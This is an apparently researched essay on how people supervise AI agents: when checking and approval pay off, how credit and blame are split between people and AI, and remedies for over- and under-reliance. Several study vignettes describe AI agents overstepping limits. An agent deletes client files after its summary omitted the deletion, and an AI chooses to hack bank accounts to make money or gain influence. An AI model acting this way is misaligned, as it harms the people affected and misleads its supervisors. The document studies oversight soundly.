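The first round earned 25 points. Each further round had a 50% chance of improving the picture, which raised the junction's total to 50, then 70, then 80, and after that by 5 at a time. Every round also carried a 2% risk of a crash, which ended the mission and lost the student the drone, worth 400 points. At 50 points, another round gains an average of 0.5 × 20 = 10 points and loses an average of 0.02 × 400 = 8, so it is worth flying. At 70 points, the average gain is only 5, less than the average loss of 8, so the drone should move on.

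Some students saw the result of each round before deciding on the next. They flew too long at 44% of junctions, stopped too early at 31% and followed the rule at 25%. The others had to fix the number of rounds in advance. At 42% of junctions they chose more than five, the number Protte and colleagues used as the standard. Feedback therefore didn't stop people from flying too long, although those who received it earned more (€5.43 compared with €4.30).

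Protte and colleagues blame overconfidence, but they didn't measure the students' confidence. Some students may have ignored the 2% risk because it looked negligible, although over 50 rounds it amounts to a 64% chance of losing the drone. The researchers also suspect a hot-hand belief, because students flew past 70 points at 83% of the junctions where they had reached it through three gains in a row, compared with 47% of the rest. But the rest include junctions where students had stopped before reaching 70 and so couldn't have flown past it.

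The rule itself allows too much risk early in the mission, because it ignores the points the drone can no longer earn at later junctions if it crashes. A calculation that includes those points shows that the drone should usually stop at 50 points for about the first six junctions and continue to 70 only at the last four. Some students whom the researchers counted as too timid were therefore right, and some whom they counted as right flew too long. This strengthens the case that many students took too much risk and weakens the case that many took too little.

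### The right to override

Supervisors may delegate more readily if they can take the decision back. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied this with 300 people who played competing sellers. In each round, 60 simulated customers, each willing to pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper seller or split evenly if prices were equal. Some participants could hand their prices to an algorithm for a whole game. Others could receive the same algorithm's recommendations and override any of them. The rest had no algorithm.

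On average, 53% of participants used the algorithm when they had to hand over every decision, compared with 82% when they could override it. This difference doesn't by itself show that people wanted control, because those who could override the algorithm weren't committing to anything by accepting its recommendations.

The overrides reduced the sellers' earnings. The algorithm charged 4 as long as both sellers did. If one undercut the other, it charged 1 until both had charged 1, and then returned to 4. Two sellers who always followed it would each earn 120 per round. When both had adopted it but could override it, they earned only 69. They often charged less than 4 when the algorithm recommended 4, and often more than 1 when it recommended 1, which delayed the return to high prices.

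But overriding wasn't always a mistake. A seller who charges 4 while the other charges 3 earns nothing in that round, so anyone who expected to be undercut had reason to depart from the recommendation. Customers also benefited, since by the last game prices were lower with either form of the algorithm than without it. The overrides had disrupted what amounted to price-fixing, which a company would miss if it judged them only by profit.

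### What control is worth

The earlier rule for checking compared the losses a check prevents with the attention it takes. A supervisor who can veto an agent's actions will also block some good ones. The average value of approving each action is then

*p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* − *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *c* the share of mistakes the supervisor catches, *L* the loss from a mistake, *f* the share of good actions they wrongly block, *G* the gain from a good action, and *k* the cost of their attention.

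In the delegation example, suppose the supervisor catches 60% of mistakes and each approval takes attention worth $10. The last column of the table multiplies losses from mistakes by 2.25 and leaves everything else unchanged.

| What the supervisor does | Average result per task | Value to a loss-averse supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to delegate | $0 | $0 |
| Delegates without approval | $45 | −$17.50 |
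| Approves each action, blocks 10% of good ones | $55.50 | $30.50 |
| Approves each action, blocks 40% of good ones | $27 | $2 |

In this example, requiring approval improves the average result only if the supervisor blocks fewer than about 21% of good actions. A loss-averse supervisor who blocks 40% will still prefer approval to letting the agent work alone, and this preference costs the company an average of $18 per task. It is a bias if the standard is the best average result. However, this supervisor would have refused to delegate the task without the right to approve actions, and the company is $27 better off than if they had refused.

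The calculation changes if approval becomes a formality. At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, approval prevents $6.80 of losses per task in this example. That is less than the $10 it costs, even if the supervisor never blocks a good action. The company would then do better without the approvals, even though they may make the supervisor feel in control.

Approval is also a poor use of attention when mistakes are easy to undo. If restoring a backup limits the loss to $50, catching 60% of mistakes saves only $1.50 per task. But if one action in 1,000 would permanently destroy records worth $1 million, a supervisor who catches only 13.6% of such actions prevents an average of $136 in losses per approval request. At one in 10,000, the average is still $13.60, so a supervisor can justify keeping control over such actions without knowing the odds precisely.

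## Dividing credit and blame between people and AI

A supervisor who keeps the right to approve an agent's actions usually has to answer for them too. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the business owner will want to know why the supervisor approved the second payment. Supervisors can anticipate this blame, so it may affect how they supervise long before anything goes wrong.

### Cause, blame and payment

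When people ask who was responsible for a result, they may mean who caused it, who deserves blame or praise, or who should pay. Suppose a supervisor approves an agent's plan to tidy a server after reading a summary that doesn't mention deleting anything, and the agent then deletes a client's files. The supervisor's approval and the agent's command both caused the loss, because the files would have survived if either had been missing. Whether the supervisor deserves blame depends on whether they could and should have noticed the problem. Contract and law determine whether their employer has to compensate the client, and an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake even when it did nothing wrong itself.

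*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, asked people separately about causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability. Participants rated AI systems and humans similarly on everything except praise, giving AI decision-makers less than they gave human judges. They held the AI similarly liable even though a computer program has no money to pay compensation.

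### Self-serving bias

People tend to take more credit for a success than blame for a failure, which psychologists call self-serving bias. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports how large this bias is between two people, which gives a baseline for judging whether AI changes it. In the study, 764 people played a foraging game in pairs. Each partner chose one of nine numbered locations, where a higher number meant a larger reward and a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the gain or loss equally. Each partner then divided the credit or blame between the two of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

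On average, the share of credit people claimed was 0.081 higher than the share of blame they accepted, as if they had claimed 54% of the credit and accepted 46% of the blame. One player may deserve more credit than blame, but the partners' true shares in each round add up to one, so accurate answers would average a half after both wins and losses. The whole gap is therefore bias, though not a very large one.

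Players who had made the bolder choice took more responsibility, especially after an attack. That is partly fair, since bolder choices made attacks more likely. Language-model agents that played the same game with each other also claimed 0.031 more credit than blame. But no person was paired with an AI, so the game can't show how people share credit with one.

### When the teammate is an AI

In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 people about decisions shared between a person and an AI. They varied whether the outcome was good or bad, and whether participants took the point of view of the person involved or of an observer. Overall, participants held the AI more responsible than the person. They tended to share credit after a good outcome and to hold a single party responsible after a bad one. This pattern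 would be self-serving only if participants usually picked the AI as the single party. Every decision involved an AI, so the results don't show whether participants would have treated a human partner the same way.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, compared AI partners with human ones. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was an employee, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility between the two with a slider, on which 50 meant an equal split. Some imagined being the first employee, and others judged someone else in that position.

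| Mistake, and whose responsibility participants rated | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, their own (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client records, someone else's | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| Filing error, someone else's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay, their own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
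| Discrimination, their own (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |
| Discrimination, someone else's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, participants put more responsibility on the employee when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think this effect is strong enough to overcome self-serving bias. But the last two rows of the table suggest that the bias was still there. With a human teammate, people gave themselves 9.8 points less responsibility than they gave someone else in the same position. With an AI teammate, they gave themselves 8.5 points less, and the two gaps were statistically indistinguishable. So people went on excusing themselves by about the usual amount, while everyone's idea of the employee's share moved up by about 10 points. (The stories were all about failures, so they can't show whether people also claim too much credit when working with an AI.)

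Nyilasy and colleagues argue that the fair answer was an even split, because participants had no reason to suspect one member over the other. This is debatable, since participants may have assumed that an employee working with an AI is supposed to check its output and can overrule it, which is often true. The slider also let participants choose only between the employee and the AI, so anyone who thought that software can't be responsible for anything had to move towards the employee, even if they blamed the bank or the company that made the AI.

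Perceived autonomy seems to be part of the explanation. Participants thought the employee acted more freely than the AI, and this belief statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's responsibility rose in the second experiment. But the researchers measured the belief without varying it, so it might be a result of the blame rather than a cause of it. They also did not register their predictions in advance, and all the mistakes were hypothetical.

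The averages don't show how much people disagreed about AI. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the answers was 24 points with a human teammate and 33 with an AI. Answers spread evenly along the whole slider would have a standard deviation of 29, which means many people must have given the AI either most of the responsibility or hardly any.

### How much the AI decided for itself

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much freedom an AI had. Participants read about a user and an AI system involved in a theft from hacked bank accounts, and rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI had chosen to hack, they gave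 the user 50 and the AI 74.

In a third version, the AI also set the goal, deciding that money would give it more influence over society. The ratings barely changed, at 49 for the user and 73 for the AI. People still put considerable blame on a user who hadn't asked for the theft or the money.

Participants' judgements of cause and blame also differed. When the AI was following orders, they rated it 62 out of 100 as a cause of the theft but only 47 for blame. They rated the user who gave the orders slightly higher for blame (87) than for cause (82).

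Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person hacked the accounts. This makes it possible to compare how much blame a person and an AI receive for the same conduct.

| What the party did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on those orders | 87 | 47 |
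| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts to make money | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the person 20 to 40 points more than the AI in every role. That may be reasonable, because a person can refuse an order to rob a bank, and participants may have doubted that the AI could. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the second was about seven years older on average, but age alone is unlikely to explain such large and consistent gaps.

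How much participants blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause of the theft, even though in this version the user had also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings stayed about the same. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28. People may therefore judge a supervisor quite differently based on two accurate incident reports if only one of them mentions the company that built the agent.

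### Why studies disagree

Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, a healthcare study that found similar blame for AI and humans, and an agricultural study in which a robot got less blame than a person for the same decision. Some of this disagreement comes from comparing the AI with different people. In the table above, the AI that chose to hack the accounts got more blame than its user (74 compared with 50) but less than a person who made the same choice (94). The comparison with the user matters more for a supervisor, who acts alongside the agent rather than in its place.

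People also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) asked participants to justify how much they blamed an AI system, its developer and its user for harm. Some replied that blame "cannot be assigned to software". Participants' general attitude toward blaming machines was the most significant factor in whether and how much they blamed the AI.

The share of participants who reject the idea of blaming a machine can even determine whether a study finds more blame for the AI or for the human. Suppose all participants agree about what an AI did and give its human partner 50 points of blame out of 100. Those who accept the idea of blaming a machine give the AI 80, and the rest give it 0. If half of the participants reject the idea, the AI averages 40 and seems to get less blame than the human. If only a quarter do, it averages 60 and seems to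 get more.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 940 people judged drivers who used either an AI assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Participants insisted that the AI assistants were only tools, yet held them partly responsible for the result, which they did not do with the ordinary instrument. The assistants got more credit for successes than blame for failures. If people have a fixed amount of credit and blame to assign, the human driver gets a smaller share of the credit than of the blame.

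In the bail study, AI got less praise than human judges. Longin and colleagues instead compared the AI's credit with its own blame, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The blamed person similarly protects the system, and the company behind it, from the consequences.

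The experiments so far only partly support this idea. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did shift responsibility onto the employee, but they weren't told how much control the employee had. The clearest case is Carro and Lagnado's third version, in which participants gave the user 49 points of blame for a plan the AI made itself, though they blamed the AI more.

In a lawsuit, though, nobody can collect damages from the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the AI's share of the blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm. In one, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI, and the AI itself. After learning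 that an AI can't legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once, for a total of 97 answers. When they had to leave the AI out, they gave the victim or the user a noticeably larger share of the fault in 71 of those answers (73%).

That figure overstates how serious the shift is. Removing the AI's 15% and scaling up the other shares to fill the gap raises everyone else's share, and this is how American courts usually deal with a party that can't pay. The victim's or the user's share rose by more than such scaling would explain in only 26 of 95 answers (27%). Some of these participants may just have changed their minds, which can't be ruled out because no group answered twice with the AI still on the list. There was also no version in which a human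 employee made the AI's mistake and then dropped out of the case.

The shift can be expensive when it happens. Three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them then gave all of the AI's share to the company, and another moved some of the company's own share to the other parties as well. The table shows what each party would pay for a loss of $100,000 if the victim's share is deducted from the compensation and the others pay in proportion to their fault.

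| Second answer (victim, company, user) | Company pays | User pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |

Under the second answer, taking the AI out of the case leaves its deployer with less of the fault than before.

The law can also separate fault from payment. In some American states, a victim can recover the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault, so the company might pay all $75,000 even though it was only 30% at fault. In other states, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. The European Union will hold makers of AI products liable without proof of negligence if the products are released on or after 9 December 2026.

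Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust the fault once they know such rules. Some participants learned a rule with a threshold, where a small change in fault could greatly change the compensation, and others learned rules without one. All of them then divided the fault a third time. Those who knew about a threshold were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

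Most people kept the question of fault separate from the question of who would pay, but those who didn't rarely admitted it. One juror raised the company's share of fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the company could have to pay everyone's share. The juror justified this with an assumption about the company's promises that wasn't in the case description.

### Delegating to escape blame

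People in charge may also try to blame the machine. In 2017, after its main German competitor went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a sharp rise in ticket prices. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) tested whether people can. In a German laboratory, 149 participants solved logic puzzles that determined someone else's pay. Each could let their own answers count or delegate to a substitute, which was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The algorithm was as accurate as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake then set a reward or penalty of up to 40 points (€4) for each possible choice and result. The average rewards were:

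| Substitute available | Own work, success | Delegated, success | Own work, failure | Delegated, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 20.3 | 20.9 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| An algorithm | 23.8 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

As in other experiments on outcome bias, people rewarded success much more than failure. After a failure, participants who had delegated to the algorithm got 4.4 points more than those who had relied on their own work, a significant difference (*p* = .041). When participants had delegated to a person instead, the difference was 1.0 point and not significant. The study concludes that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

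This doesn't follow, because the study didn't test whether 4.4 differs from 1.0. A rough test based on the published *p*-values gives a difference of 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 9, so chance could easily explain it. Delegating to the algorithm also earned 3.2 points more after a success, when there was no blame to shift. Participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm.

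Participants did not behave as if they expected an algorithm to protect them from blame. When the substitute was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .28). Whether they delegated depended on how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong. Ismagilova's managers, described earlier, also showed no sign of using an algorithm to avoid blame.

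The largest study of the question, *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), did find more delegation to AI than to other people. In its two experiments, 5,639 people were given a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. Those who delegated never found out which donation was made.

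Most people in both experiments made the choice themselves. In the first, 17% delegated it when they could use an AI and 7% when they could use a person. In the second, which had broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

To test whether people use AI to get rid of a moral burden, Hüholt and Szech told half of the participants in the second experiment that the donation was imaginary. If people do use AI this way, they should delegate to it more when the donation is real. Participants delegated to AI more often when the donation was real (30% compared with 26%), but to a human less often (16% compared with 21%). People who delegated also felt less responsible than people who chose for themselves, and this difference was larger with an AI. But delegating may not have caused the difference, because people who feel less responsible to begin with may be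 more willing to delegate.

Participants seemed to think more highly of AI when they could delegate a real decision to it. They rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. When they could delegate to a person instead, they rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech infer that people talk themselves into trusting AI to justify delegating to it. Participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, so the difference doesn't just reflect their existing attitudes to AI, but it is small (0.17 standard deviations).

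The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest a simpler motive, that they expected the AI to decide better. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, these figures were 4% and 44%. People may be reluctant to admit that they want to avoid responsibility, but many of those who delegated to a person did admit it. It is also reasonable to expect an AI to compare two charities better than a randomly chosen stranger would. Avoiding responsibility probably explains some of the delegation to AI, but this evidence doesn't show that it explains most of it.

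### Feeling responsible

Blame can make supervisors careful only if they feel that the result depends on them. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined when they feel this way. In the experiment, 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies, such as bad weather. For each emergency, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or ruled some out as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

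The AI left the correct action available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and responsibility ratings did not detectably differ among those three groups. The number of actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in how participants' ratings ranked, a very large effect, and nearly all of it came from the difference between having one action and having several. So even a choice between two actions seems enough to make a supervisor feel responsible.

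People who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible for the last crash than people who had only one, even though none of those actions could have prevented it. They seem to have put themselves in a moral crumple zone. However, they had also made more mistakes in the first nine emergencies, and may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered.

The group that felt least responsible was offered only one action, and it performed best because the AI had removed every wrong answer. People in this group rejected the action in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues see a dilemma, since restricting supervisors' choices can make the system safer but leaves nobody who feels responsible for it. The AI's advice was perfect in the first nine emergencies, which hides the main danger. If the AI had sometimes left only a wrong action, the people who felt least responsible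 would have been the only ones who could reject it.

A supervisor who can only approve or reject an agent's plan is in much the same position as the participants with one action. But an office supervisor can usually ask the agent for another plan or do the task by hand, and so may feel more responsible than those participants did.

### Deferring to the AI to be safe

Supervisors who expect to be judged may choose the action that is easiest to defend, which in medicine can mean agreeing with the AI. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too.

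The jurors had some reason to blame radiologists more when the AI had caught the abnormality. An abnormality that the AI also missed was probably hard to see, and a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence. But jurors only see cases in which something went wrong. Nobody sues a radiologist for rightly ignoring a false alarm, so radiologists who are usually right to overrule the AI get no credit for it when they are sued over a mistake.

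A simple rule shows how this can distort decisions. Suppose a supervisor believes that an AI's recommendation is wrong with probability *q*, and that the only alternative is right whenever the AI is wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the supervisor should overrule the AI when *q* is above 50%. Someone who wants to minimise their own blame will instead overrule it only when

*q* > *B*(overrule) / (*B*(overrule) + *B*(follow)),

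where *B*(overrule) is the blame for wrongly overruling the AI and *B*(follow) is the blame for following it into a mistake. If wrongly overruling it brings twice as much blame, the supervisor has to be more than 67% sure that the AI is wrong.

If a supervisor is 60% sure the AI is wrong in each of 100 cases, and that confidence is accurate, following the AI leads to 60 mistakes and overruling it leads to 40. A supervisor who follows the AI for fear of blame therefore makes 20 extra mistakes, each of them easy to defend. An investigator might call this automation bias, even though the supervisor checked the recommendations and didn't trust them.

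Where people blame a supervisor more for trusting a machine, the supervisor will instead overrule it too often. If following the AI into a mistake brings twice as much blame as wrongly overruling it, the supervisor will overrule it whenever *q* is above 33%. In 100 cases where the AI is 40% likely to be wrong, overruling it also causes, on average, 20 more mistakes than following it.

Expected blame can also stop a supervisor from using an agent at all. In the earlier task, the agent has a 95% chance of saving the company $100 and a 5% chance of costing it $1,000, for an average gain of $45. A supervisor who gets half of the credit and half of the blame expects $47.50 of credit and $25 of blame, and will delegate. But if colleagues give the agent most of the credit when it succeeds and the supervisor most of the blame when it fails, the supervisor might get 30% of the credit and 60% of the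 blame. The supervisor then expects $28.50 of credit and $30 of blame, and will refuse to delegate even though delegating would make the company money on average.

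## What reduces these errors

Making supervisors more suspicious of an AI is fairly easy, but suspicious supervisors also reject good work. A remedy for overreliance can therefore leave them trusting the AI too little.

Suppose an AI gets 90% of tasks right, and its supervisor catches 40% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. The table compares two remedies that both raise the share of wrong answers caught to 60%.

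| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Mistakes per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40% | 5% | 105 |
| The supervisor becomes more suspicious of everything | 60% | 15% | 175 |
| The supervisor gets a better way to check | 60% | 5% | 85 |

The two remedies would score equally in a trial that counted only the wrong answers caught. But if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, general suspicion does more harm than good unless the AI gets more than a third of tasks wrong. With this AI, suspicion helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer is over 4.5 times as bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they accept correct output.

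Researchers can measure both by recording a person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as dropping a right answer to follow wrong advice, and correct reliance as dropping a wrong answer to follow right advice. People can also reject correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies this design to identifying aircraft and labels the advice as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, so it can also compare how people respond to each. But making a first judgement may make people more careful, so a trial also needs a group that sees the advice straight away.

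Remedies for trusting an AI too little need to be tested for whether they also make people rely on a poor one. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This helps when the algorithm forecasts better than they do, but it could equally lead them to use one that forecasts worse.

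### Judging a decision before its result

Reviewers can't show outcome bias if they judge a decision before anyone knows the result. Few companies could review every agent's task this way, but a supervisor can write down beforehand the estimated risk and the reason for checking or not checking. If the supervisor estimated a 1% risk and everyone remembers it as 5% after the task fails, the note will show the original estimate.

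If nobody wrote a note, a company can hide the result from the reviewers. It could mix the failed task's log with nine logs from similar tasks that went well, remove the endings, and ask reviewers which decisions look unsound. If they pick out the failed task no more often than the others, its log probably contained no clear warning. Reviewers have to read ten times as much, though, and will be able to guess the ending from some logs.

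Asking reviewers to argue for other outcomes works better than telling them to ignore the result, which takes less effort but barely helped Fischhoff's students. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues reduced hindsight bias among neuropsychologists by having them give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right.

Hiding results also discards evidence, which matters when an AI gives an answer without showing its reasoning. A company can grade individual decisions without looking at their results and still use those results to estimate how reliable the agent is.

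### Accountability for the process

Supervisors may also make better decisions if they have to explain how they reached them, not just how they turned out. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People must know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must expect a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement. They must also not know the audience's views, because otherwise they tend to adopt them. A supervisor who knows that their manager likes the new agent may approve its work without careful review.

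The evidence on whether accountability reduces automation errors is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots described earlier.

Accountability for results can also work better than its reputation suggests. In a 2017 study by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues, over a thousand people made forecasts for ten months. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning did lead people to share more useful knowledge with others. The forecasters had many results, so luck could even out. A supervisor who processes thousands of similar invoices is in much the same position, but a supervisor who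 guards against a rare disaster has too few results for luck to even out.

Judging the process can also reward routine checking that catches little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants nearly always went beyond the required checks but still missed most of the silent defects. A manager who counted checks would have rated them highly. It would be more useful to ask what kind of failure each check could have revealed.

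### Keeping better records

A running record of an agent's tasks and failures should help a supervisor who would otherwise rely on a handful of memories. No published trial seems to have tested this with AI agents, but the description-experience gap gives some reason for optimism, because people take rare losses more seriously when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience.

Supervisors may take small written risks too seriously. Under the 1992 estimates from prospect theory, people treat a written 1% risk of loss as if it were about 4%. In the earlier cost example, a check worth $30 would then seem worth about $120, so the supervisor would pay $40 for it. A written record of the risk could therefore lead supervisors from checking too little to checking too much, unless it also shows what the risk costs and what a check would save.

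It also helps to know where an AI fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who each labelled 30 items. Depending on the task, the items were satellite images, photographs of birds or reviews that might be fake. One group had no AI. A second group had an AI and knew it was 90% accurate overall. A third group also learned the AI's accuracy on two types of item where it did much worse.

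These descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items with a description, and they tended to rely on it more for the other items. Descriptions can therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, which a general warning is unlikely to do. The benefit depended on the task. A description adds little if the AI's mistakes are already obvious, or if people can't tell apart the two birds that the AI confuses. Each group had only 25 people per task.

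Supervisors who override an AI also need to find out when it was right. Suppose a supervisor overrode 200 recommendations last year, and a colleague investigates a random 30 of them and finds that the AI was right in 21. The AI was probably right in 52% to 83% of the 200 cases. If wrongly overriding the AI does as much harm as wrongly following it, the supervisor would have done better to follow all 200 recommendations.

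No one seems to have tested this remedy with real supervisors either, and the closest evidence is discouraging. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, seeing what rejected advice would have earned didn't stop players from rejecting it again. An occasional summary of many overrides might be harder to dismiss than the result of each one. The remedy only works for tasks where someone can find out afterwards what the right answer was. For example, a supervisor can learn whether a rejected invoice was genuine, but often can't learn how a rejected business plan would have turned out.

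### Showing what each agent did

Supervisors of several agents might correct the right one more often if a display showed what each agent had contributed to a result. No published trial seems to have tested whether such displays improve corrections. In Parakh and Feigh's study, for example, players never saw how much each AI had affected the score.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, recommends letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. This could help with errors like one they came across in a biology laboratory. When an agent moved data between two programming languages, labels on a fly's movements could slip by one video frame because one language counts from zero and the other from one. The resulting plot would still look plausible, so a scientist would have to check the transfer to find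 the mistake.

A display that gives each agent a share of the blame could mislead. In the earlier shop example, a price cut and a small order together cost $12,000, and changing either would have saved the whole amount. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory for dividing a joint result, would assign $6,000 to each agent. The owner might then think both agents need fixing, when fixing one would be enough.

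Replaying the task may be more informative. Because agents are software, a company can often rerun a task in a test environment with one agent changed and everything else the same, which it couldn't do with employees. Agents don't behave identically every time, so the company would have to compare several runs of each version. Explaining how actions and results are connected may also help, as it did in Hirata and colleagues' shape task.

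### Warning people about errors

The easiest remedy for automation bias is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with an imaginary disease. Participants decided whether each patient was ill by judging whether a picture of tissue had more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI and another 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60. These ten all had the same 60–40 mix of colours, and the AI was right on samples with the opposite mix.

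In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the last experiment, another group read the warning but worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples.

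| Experiment and message | Mix the AI got wrong, AI on | Same mix, AI off | Opposite mix, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| 3: warning, but no AI at any time | 4% | 6% | 13% (without AI) |

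Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy, but the first experiment doesn't establish this. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better during the second half of the AI's advice than the group with no message, but the difference between it and the "80% correct" group was far from significant.

The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third while the AI was on. Together, the experiments give a rough estimate of 9 percentage points fewer errors, with a 95% interval from 1 to 16. Vicente and Matute also report that the warning in the third experiment protected people after the AI was off, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, with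 a gap of again about 9 points and a rough interval from 0 to 18. A warning probably helps somewhat but leaves most of the problem in place.

The last column shows no clear sign that warnings made people reject good advice, but participants could see the right answer in the picture, so checking took almost no effort. Warnings may have worse side effects when checking is hard and people can only choose whether to trust the AI.

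In the third experiment, the best way to reduce errors overall was to work without the AI. People without it misclassified about 3% of the first 60 samples, compared with over 6% in both groups with AI. The AI did help with the opposite mix, where people without it made more mistakes, but the harm from its bad advice outweighed the benefit of its good advice.

Knowing how often an AI fails is also not enough. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, but they still followed its wrong advice most often. They needed to know which samples it got wrong, the kind of information Cabrera and colleagues gave their participants.

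### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

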